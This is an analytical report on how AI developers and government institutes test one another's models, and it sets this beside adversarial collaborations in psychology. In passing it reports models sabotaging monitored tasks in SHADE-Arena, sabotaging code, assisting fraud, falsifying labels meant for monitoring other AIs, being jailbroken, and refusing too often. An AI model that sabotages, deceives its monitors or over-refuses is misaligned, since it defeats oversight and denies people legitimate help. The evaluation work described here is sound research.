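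Anthropic had the same difficulty testing OpenAI's models. Most of its tests ran in a text-based set-up that did not follow OpenAI's recommended way of using its API, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also relied on "prefill", in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. OpenAI's API did not offer this to outsiders. The effect of lacking prefill is harder to guess, but it may have spared OpenAI's models some of the pressure that Claude faced. Anthropic acknowledged both problems.

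It also acknowledged that it had relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the results, which could have introduced bias. Any bias in favour of Claude models was too weak to put Opus 4 ahead of o3.

### What a refusal is worth

OpenAI ran two tests of factual accuracy without letting the models search the web. One asked for details about real people, such as a birth date or a spouse, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a single error. The Claude models hallucinated very rarely, but only because they so often declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers and also hallucinated more. (GPT-4o, which does no explicit reasoning, did best.)

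On SimpleQA, the other test, the Claude models' refusal rates varied by subject. Both models refused about 33% of history questions, but on music questions Opus 4 refused 62% and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. When they answered, their ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same as o3's.

That last result means the ranking depends almost entirely on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model gets one point for each right answer, loses *k* points for each wrong one and gets nothing for a refusal, its score is *R* − *kW*, where *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose that half of each model's answers are right, and that a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions while a bold one answers 90.

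- If *k* = 1, both score 0.
- If *k* = 2, the cautious model scores 15 − 30 = −15 and the bold one 45 − 90 = −45.
- If *k* = ½, the cautious model scores 7.5 and the bold one 22.5.

More generally, if both models have the same ratio of right to wrong answers, the cautious one scores higher when *k* is larger than that ratio and lower when *k* is smaller. OpenAI considers a refusal better than a wrong answer, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set a value for *k*.

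With no agreed value for refusals, OpenAI interpreted them both favourably and unfavourably. It credited the Claude models with being aware of their uncertainty, but wrote that their refusals limit their usefulness and recommended "specific attention here in the future for Claude models". Emphasising usefulness favours OpenAI, whereas counting only errors would have favoured Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged that models may do worse without web search because their developers expect them to have it, and that the questions become almost trivial with it.

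Anthropic made a similar complaint about OpenAI's o3, which had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals in Anthropic's tests, at about 4% in extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Each company therefore found that one of the other's models refused too much on questions that the model's own developer had not asked.

### Whose dangers count as central

OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests of "Spirituality & Gratitude", "Bizarre Behavior" and whistleblowing because they covered "less conventional scenarios". It valued them as further confirmation that its models generalize well beyond the areas it prioritizes.

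The remark is friendly but presents Anthropic's priorities as extras. OpenAI can then take good results as confirmation that its models are sound and treat bad results as peripheral. This framing favours OpenAI, even though the test scores stay the same and OpenAI hid nothing. Whistleblowing also needed more discussion than it got, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a model that reports its operator's crimes has misbehaved. Until the two companies settle that, a whistleblowing rate cannot count for or against either of them.

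Anthropic's interpretation of its sabotage results raises a similar problem, but this time the interpretation favors Anthropic. It used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model tries to carry out a hidden harmful job alongside its official one while being monitored. The Claude models succeeded most often, which Anthropic attributed mainly to their greater general ability as agents. After adjusting for differences in ability, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage.

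The raw success rate is the better guide to how much damage a model could do, because sabotage that succeeds through general competence is still harmful. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether a model has a specific skill at evading oversight. Anthropic disclosed both, but a partner whose main fear was sabotage might well have put the raw figure first.

### What the companies had not agreed on

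OpenAI and Anthropic had no shared protocol and did not publicly pre-register their tests, which would have meant publishing a dated record of methods and decision rules before the results were known. So readers cannot check whether either company dropped a test that went badly for it. The companies also had no adjudicator, a third party accepted by both, to rule on disputed grades such as the one about the landlord.

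The developers had not agreed on how to interpret the results, and this affected the conclusions they drew. OpenAI concluded that reasoning models "tended to give the strongest performance across the evaluations" and treated Anthropic's results for o3 as outside confirmation. But o4-mini is also a reasoning model, and Anthropic grouped it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as much too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI's own scheming tests also showed no consistent advantage for reasoning models.

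Journalists chose different readings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* lists o4-mini among the models that resist jailbreaks, while Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) lists it among those more willing to cooperate with abuse. Each claim has support in one of the two companies' reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, although Anthropic's comparison across most categories was with Opus 4.

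Neither company dominated the exchange. Each controlled its own half, and there was no common conclusion for either to control. OpenAI recommended that people read both reports, but anyone who read only one saw an account in which a single company had chosen the dangers, the set-up and the wording.

### The case for a loose format

The companies went from the start of testing to publication in less than three months. A shared protocol would have required them to agree on what counts as a wrongful refusal or an acceptable act of whistleblowing, and the models might have been out of date before they did. Even without that delay, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared.

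Neither company needed the other's consent to include an awkward test. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, describes the aim as surfacing blind spots in each company's internal evaluations. If both had to approve every test, they might first reject the ones most likely to expose a blind spot. OpenAI found the exercise straightforward to run but thought more standardized testing software would help. It thought government institutes and other independent evaluators were well placed to provide that software.

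Some of the findings are also more credible because they went against the commercial interest of the company that published them. Anthropic, for example, reported that an OpenAI model was better aligned than Anthropic's own flagship. Anthropic's misuse findings made OpenAI look bad, but OpenAI accepted that they broadly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic also released evaluation materials so that others could repeat some of the work.

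The loose format works well for finding faults. If GPT-4.1 gives a simulated terrorist detailed help, its safeguards have a gap, and it makes little difference who wrote the prompt. The format works badly for ranking models or declaring one safe, because those judgments depend on which tests the tester left out and how it weighted the rest. Both companies' caveats about comparison are fairly consistent with this distinction, though the companies did not always follow it in their summaries.

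### The contract that was never signed

In 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a more formal arrangement, a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models to look for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. The Information first reported the talks, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives the main terms. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased models. Each promised not to retain the other's data during testing.

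These terms would have legally required the companies to give each other roughly the same access as in 2025. Since the models would already have been on sale, a bad result could have led to a fix or a withdrawal, but it could not have affected the decision to release. The reported terms cover only access and data. Any rules in the draft for choosing tests, grading answers or settling disagreements have not become public. Without such rules, each company would have kept full control of its own half of the evaluation, as before.

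It is unclear why the talks failed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relies on a summary of the reporting by The AI Daily Brief, a news program, which said that "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan's account is therefore at least third-hand. Its subtitle refers to what "the reason it collapsed reveals", but the article never establishes a reason. The headline in 华尔街见闻 describes the companies as still in talks. The safest reading is that they came close to a contract, did not sign it, and have not publicly explained why.

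Ehsan lists plausible obstacles. The article is investment commentary for Microsoft shareholders and cites none of the negotiators, so the obstacles are better read as reasons such a contract is hard to sign than as an explanation of what happened to this one.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means using a stronger model's outputs to train a cheaper model that approximates it. A rival allowed to send a model thousands of test questions could use the answers for distillation. The rival also learns where the model's safeguards fail.

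For models already on sale, the added risk seems small. Anthropic's 50 investigations of about 100 turns each come to about 5,000 turns per model, and a determined rival could buy far more as an ordinary customer. The customer's terms of use may forbid this, but so can a testing contract. Access is still a source of tension. Techzine reports that Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to Claude over its terms of use, apparently for reasons unrelated to the exchange. The risk would be much greater for unreleased models, which may be why the draft excluded them.

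李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* reports on a proposal Elon Musk made at the All-In Summit on September 15, 2026. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both developers, wants a developer to open its API to competitors before releasing a model, so that each of them can run its own safety tests. He argued that developers cannot grade their own homework, and that varied outside tests would make it harder to train a model just to pass them. If a tester tried to distill the model, Musk suggested, the developer could see it in the logs.

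That remedy is hard to reconcile with a promise to retain no data, because an audit for distillation requires a record of what the tester asked. Settling a dispute over grading requires the answers as well, and OpenAI could correct its jailbreak results only because its researchers could reread them. Depending on what the draft meant by "data", the clause could have protected both companies' secrets but made their findings impossible to check. A neutral party could perhaps hold the transcripts for a fixed period, though that would give one more organization access to them.

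### A written warning from a rival

Musk also said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". He sees this as an advantage because it gives companies a strong reason to take warnings seriously. Ehsan thinks it also gives them a reason not to join, since a written warning creates a record that the company knew of the risk, and a company that stays out never receives one. He therefore thinks that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, and that a rule imposed on everyone would remove the disadvantage of going first.

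The argument has some force, but the 2025 exchange counts against the strong version. Anthropic publicly reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would assist with simulated requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks, and OpenAI had agreed to the exercise that produced this finding. Companies also create such records whenever their own staff test a model and write down the results. A rival's warning before release would probably be more damaging in court than either kind of record, because it would be specific, timely and from a competent outsider.

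Liability also makes it more important who sets the threshold. If a red flag can delay a launch or support a lawsuit, the tester has a commercial reason to raise one, and the tested company has a reason to insist on soft wording. In 2025 a company could dismiss a result it disliked as coming from a less conventional test, but that would be harder if a jury might see the result.

### Antitrust

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint includes a written statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver,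 and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company would not wait for one.

The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not testing. A contract under which two companies exchange test results leaves each free to release what it likes. It would look more like an agreement to slow down if a bad result obliged the developer to postpone a launch. Designers of joint evaluations therefore face a trade-off, because the rules that would give the results consequences are also the most likely to raise competition-law concerns. Ehsan adds that two dominant companies certifying each other could raise barriers for smaller rivals without improving safety much.

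In September, OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not think such coordination requires a waiver. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, compared the coordination to the aviation industry, where companies have long helped one another with safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. The lawsuit was probably not the reason the testing contract the companies discussed earlier in the year fell through, but it may well make their lawyers more cautious about the next one.

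### Since September 2026

In a July interview, Musk had already called for rival laboratories to review models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The most immediate step he proposed then was a call every few weeks between the leading companies to discuss safety and security. After the more detailed proposal in September, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

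Even so, no developers appear to have published a new round of reciprocal testing by early December 2026. Musk's version would not solve the problem of control from 2025, because each rival would still bring its own tests and grade the answers itself. But if several rivals tested the same model, any one company's priorities would carry less weight than in an exchange between two companies.

Developers can also test one another's commercial models without negotiating an agreement. In July 2026 Anthropic published simulations run on at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and several of its own. Models in these simulations sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. Without an agreement, however, the tester has no right to relaxed safeguards or advice on the set-up, and the other developers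 have no say in how the results are worded.

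## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, and these institutes have published more joint work than companies have. Their experience helps show how much a result depends on the team that ran the test. It is a poor guide to how commercial rivals would behave, because the institutes do not sell the models they test.

### The American and British tests of late 2024

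In late 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, which followed on December 5. (The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and the British one is the present AISI.)

The tests of Claude by US AISI and UK AISI covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, but the two worked together on method and interpretation (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both tried their tests on a practice set of tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts and environments before running the full set. They also used the same kind of simple agent loop and calculated error bars in the same way.

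Where their tests differed, the two institutes published the results side by side instead of combining them. This mattered for o1, which did better than the best comparison model on one institute's hacking challenges and worse on the other's. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On its "apprentice"-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. Some of this difference may be chance, since a score of 45% on 40 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points (√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.08). The choice of challenges probably mattered too, because o1 was unusually good at cryptography.

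Readers could see both institutes' hacking results, so neither set dominated, but the overall summary was less balanced. NIST, the American institute's parent body, described o1 as largely on par with the comparison models except for its extra ability in cryptography, which was an American finding. NIST made no exception for the British finding that o1 solved 50% of software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the best comparison model. That emphasis makes sense for institutes looking for new dangers, but someone choosing a model for engineering work would have wanted the summary to emphasize the software engineering result instead.

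The American institute published its biology findings for both models, but the British institute published none of its own, so outsiders cannot check whether the British results would have changed the conclusion.

The institutes had tuned their agent software to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to avoid underestimating a new danger, and warned that this tuning could create arbitrary differences from other models. The version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. A company that stood to gain from a low score would have had little reason to make these changes.

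The institutes also never had to agree on a verdict. In their report on Claude, they warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model is or isn't safe to release.

### Three teams, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B to find out whether their methods matched. They used public benchmarks that were already too easy to be informative about the model.

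One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used identical examples. The American team still measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams found the cause by sharing their code and output logs and reading the transcripts together. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules for extracting the final answer from its text. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The British figure was 94.8%.

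The teams could attribute the original gap of 6.5 points to differences in set-up only because they had all tested the same model. If Singapore had tested one company's model and the United States another's, the gap would have looked like a difference between the models.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Its F1 score combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer it gives) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The British team scored 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. This time there was no bug to fix. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. The Singaporean team added four examples to its instructions.

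Sharing logs cannot settle a difference like this, because both figures are correct but measure slightly different things. The American figure is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one to what it does with a plain request. The 2026 guide from the renamed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders across models, but lets prompts and settings vary if the aim is to find each model's best performance. To follow this advice, rival developers would first have to agree on the aim. The guide also recommends that evaluators record every change they make, with the reason and the effect.

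### Translation, graders and the law

The second exercise, published in February 2025, covered the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual strand, which tested privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. The United Kingdom led a hacking strand and ran Mistral Large on the public benchmark Cybench and on an internal French one. This time the hacking teams agreed on their prompts before starting, which saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

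Translation could change the results a great deal. In Japan's own run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model the figures were 33% and 23%. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), did not find this gap in every test. On a small set of privacy questions, one model did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

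The choice of grader also affected the results. An AI model graded every answer, and then people who knew the language graded them again. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The AI grader often accepted these answers.

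In Japan's results, human graders found 81 of 400 answers from one model unacceptable. The AI grader flagged 41 of those 81 and no others, which lowered the failure rate from about 20% to 10%. If the threshold had been 15%, the model would have passed only with the AI grader.

Human annotators also disagreed with one another. The model gave similar answers in English and French to a prompt about how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The English annotator considered the answer too vague to act on, while the French annotator found it actionable. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, so up to a fifth could come from differences between graders.

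Canada's institute objected to some of the prompts. It had translated them into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants living under Canadian law. One prompt was based on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request no longer tested misuse. Canada "strongly" advised the Network to consider regional and cultural context in future. Two developers with different usage policies could easily have the same problem, since a request that one forbids may be acceptable to the other.

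### The exercise on agents

In July 2025 the nine members other than the United States published a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-written phishing emails and assistants that handle personal data as reasons for Singapore's strand. Slides by the Korea AISI had also listed bias as a candidate topic. The institutes do not seem to have published how they chose between the candidates, although one member's priorities could most easily have prevailed at that stage.

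In Singapore's strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The larger model passed 46% on average and the smaller one 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The disagreement was often over an agent that began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

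Annotators also disagreed about the tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The answer determines whether an agent that completes the task passes or fails. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on the pass and fail conditions of such tasks in advance. The pass rate also mixed safety with competence, because an agent that couldn't use the tools could fail a harmless task.

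Members corrected one another's methods. After the second exercise, Japan pointed out that annotators could see which model they were grading and what the AI grader had decided. In the third, Singapore kept the AI graders' verdicts on a separate sheet. France noticed that the AI graders were also being asked to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and wrote simpler instructions.

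In the hacking strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, with agreed baseline settings, then changed one setting at a time. They used Cybench (40 tasks) and an easier benchmark, Intercode (79 tasks).

| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, from Intercode to Cybench | Success fell from 67.5% to 10.5% | Success fell from 56.5% to 8.2% |
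| Randomness setting ("temperature"), from 0.55 to 1.15, on Intercode | Average score fell by 39% | Little effect |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no gain | Almost no gain on Intercode; no data for Cybench |
| Extra reasoning instructions, on Intercode | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Step-by-step instructions with an example, on Intercode | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |

The benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. When the team analyzed all the variations together, changing the prompts had no significant effect. Two developers with limited time to negotiate should therefore probably spend more of it choosing tests than wording prompts.

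Model F seemed less sensitive to temperature than Model E. However, the institutes had run Model F, but not Model E, with two further settings that restricted it to the likelier next words. Seah and colleagues think these settings explain the difference. So even partners who had agreed on a baseline could have mistaken an effect of their set-up for a feature of a model.

Findings about test settings also go out of date. In 2025, neither model benefited much from more than a million tokens, but in the later AISI test that OpenAI cites, performance was still rising at 100 million.

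Some failures were caused by the test setup rather than the models. The instructions for one hacking task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The institutes found the mistake by reading transcripts, since a score alone would not have revealed it.

### Who controls a strand

Giving a participant its own strand ensures that somebody tests the danger it cares about, but it also makes the strand's outcome depend on that participant's judgement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded the published role of every member in the three exercises. In each exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

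Contributing tasks gives a member much less control than leading a strand. For the exercise on agents, Kenya wrote ten tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud. Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules, so Kenya had little control over what counted as failure. Kenya's tasks were also only about an eighth of those on fraud, so failing all ten would have lowered the fraud pass rate by at most 13 percentage points. Kiswahili was also one of the three languages in which the AI judges were least reliable.

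Adan and colleagues caution that we cannot tell from public documents whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, has documented model runs. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its metrics and scoring, and get direct access to the models.

Splitting the tests this way between two rival companies would protect both sets of priorities, but it would be close to reciprocal testing because each company would be the sole judge of its own half. The o1 hacking tests were better in this respect because both institutes tested the same danger. Duplication costs more and can produce conflicting results, as it did there, but readers can learn from the conflict that the answer depends on the choice of tests.

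### What carries over to rival companies

The technical lessons should also apply to tests between developers, since a token limit that cuts off a model's reasoning lowers the score no matter who set it. Developers may not cooperate as readily, though. The Network's reports on the second and third exercises did not identify which model had which safety score, and said that the results were not the main point. When debugging raised Singapore's score by six points, no member lost anything. A developer would have more reason to resist a correction that made its own product look worse. The no-retention clause in the companies' 2026 draft contract might also have kept them from exchanging output logs as the Network's teams did.

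Institutes have their own interests. CAISI (2026) called the Network's consensus on good practice "preliminary" and said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. But no institute appears to have published a dissenting statement on a joint result. Canada's complaint about the Cantonese prompts comes closest, but it concerned the method.

There may have been few opportunities since. Adan and colleagues, who searched up to October 2026, found no later joint exercise by the whole Network. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller one, in which South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during ordinary multi-step tasks.

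The Network has instead published statements of principle. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions, including what evaluators should prioritize and what they should disclose. Participants also failed to agree on how flexible a template for reports should be. By July, members had addressed some of these questions in separate papers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada argued for maximum transparency except about dangerous details. France argued for starting with the decision that a test will inform, and Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Because each wrote about a different question, readers cannot tell from the papers where the three disagree.

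## What adversarial collaborations have achieved and where they failed

The government institutes could publish conflicting results side by side because they didn't have to agree on what the results meant. Adversarial collaboration is more demanding because participants have to state in advance how each possible result would affect their views. Psychologists have worked this way since at least 1988, and their record shows fairly well which disagreements the method can settle.

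### The protocol

The best-known version comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman disagreed about the cause of a common reasoning error, and Barbara Mellers served as their arbiter. They suggest eight steps:

1. A researcher who is tempted to publish a critique of a rival's work proposes a joint study instead. If the two are far apart in theory or in laboratory routine, they ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter. The arbiter coordinates the work, rules on disagreements and collects the data.
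2. Both sides agree on the details of a first study. Each names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains how it would interpret results that contradict its theory. The arbiter records all this.
3. If the two sides dispute unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment.
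5. Everyone signs a single article. If serious disagreements remain, each side writes its own discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit set beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. The article then has to report that this happened.
7. The participants work to deadlines, because delay tends to breed discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns journal editors that requests for major revisions may be impossible to meet.

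The sixth step prevents a side that dislikes the results from suppressing them by withdrawing. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* kept that option, since any of them could have withdrawn silently. The written predictions in the second step guard against honest mistakes, since people who get a disappointing result may misremember what they had expected.

Mellers and colleagues adapted the list after their own mishaps, so their study did not test the finished protocol. They also called the method new, but four months later an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had used it earlier.

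### One experiment for each side

The dispute was about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is outspoken and cares about social justice. Many people consider it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make the error because Linda resembles their image of a feminist bank teller. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" contributed to the error in one version of the experiment. "We invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone in either group, and some participants might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way.

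Hertwig therefore proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted it would persist. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The error shows up as a higher average estimate for the combined description than for "bank tellers" alone.

| Experiment | Other items to judge | "Bank tellers" | With "and" | With "and are" |
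|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, designed jointly (about 108 students per group) | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig (about 96 per group) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman (about 40 per group) | Five, with an instruction to rank them first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favored Kahneman. Hertwig then suggested removing the unrelated item that students had judged alongside the description, and the error vanished with his wording. Kahneman suggested adding more such items, and the error came back. Each man's follow-up produced the result he had predicted. If only one man had been allowed a follow-up, his set-up could have decided the conclusion. Because the article reports both, readers learn that the error depends on whether people are comparing several items, which neither man had anticipated.

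Both men had also expected a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists", to remove the error, but it did not in the first experiment.

Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that the experiments had found conditions under which people avoid it. They still disagreed about the explanation. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments conclusively rejected Hertwig's hypothesis, while Hertwig thought it too early to rule out a subtler role for ambiguity. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The error recurred for Linda, where the results did not support the ambiguity explanation,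 but it did not appear for a second fictional character.

### Disputes that came down to procedure

Latham, Erez and Locke's 1988 collaboration reached a clearer resolution. Erez had found that people commit more strongly to a goal and perform better when they help set it, while Latham had found that participation makes little difference. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes how Latham and Erez systematically reviewed each other's studies, with Locke as mediator. The two then designed four experiments together.

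The conflict came mainly from the instructions given to people who had no say in their goal. Erez told them the goal very briefly, while Latham also tried to win them over. Participation looked valuable compared with a curt order, but much less so compared with a persuasive explanation.

Kahneman and Mellers used the method again with Matthew Killingsworth in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). Kahneman had reported, with Angus Deaton, that happiness stops rising above a certain income, but Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. The three reanalyzed Killingsworth's data and found a plateau only among the least happy people. Kahneman's yes-or-no questions had not distinguished happy people from very happy ones, and Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he averaged over everyone.

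In both cases the two sides disagreed about a fact because their methods differed, and they could find the difference by closely examining each other's work. The American and Singaporean institutes found the cause of their conflicting mathematics scores in much the same way. Two developers who get different rates of deception from the same model should also be able to find the cause, provided they can see each other's prompts and transcripts.

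### Collaborations that changed few minds

Dora Matzke and colleagues (2015) tested the claim that moving one's eyes from side to side improves memory. Believers and skeptics agreed publicly on a design and an analysis plan, and promised to submit the findings to a journal whatever the outcome. The eye movements did not help people recall words. The skeptics then suggested that questionable research practices might partly explain the earlier positive studies, and the believers responded with a statistical analysis of that literature. The agreement had covered how to run and analyze the new experiment, but not what its result would imply about the earlier ones.

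Nelson Cowan and colleagues (2020) describe a longer project in which three laboratories with different theories of working memory ran joint studies over several years. They concluded that senior researchers will not usually abandon a favored theory, but that the theories become more alike because they all have to account for the same growing body of accepted results.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who have taken part in such projects, found a similar pattern. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. One respondent objected to the question because scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science". That may be a reasonable position in psychology, but it would be an odd one for developers, because their beliefs about a model influence whether they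 release it.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness is probably the most elaborate adversarial collaboration so far. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large part in this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system work together and locates it mainly toward the back of the brain.

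In February 2023, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, the plan for two experiments that the consortium had devised with proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes how independent laboratories recorded brain activity with three techniques, each on a separate group of people. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in April 2025 in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Leading proponents of both theories co-authored the paper, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory.

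*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed in the study, which had 256 participants and used pass and fail criteria that both camps had accepted. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappears, and integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the brain, but the researchers found neither.

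Suggesting that the instruments missed the prefrontal burst is a weak defense of workspace theory, because the same sites had responded strongly when the image appeared and other regions had responded when it vanished. Even so, the theory's proponents published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium declined to give a verdict, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a theory has a core surrounded by auxiliary assumptions, and that a failed prediction counts against the whole without showing which part is wrong. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to monkeys and mice.

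In September 2023, after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected in part to press coverage that presented it as a leading theory. The consortium's agreement bound only the two camps, not outside scientists who thought one of the theories did not deserve a test.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

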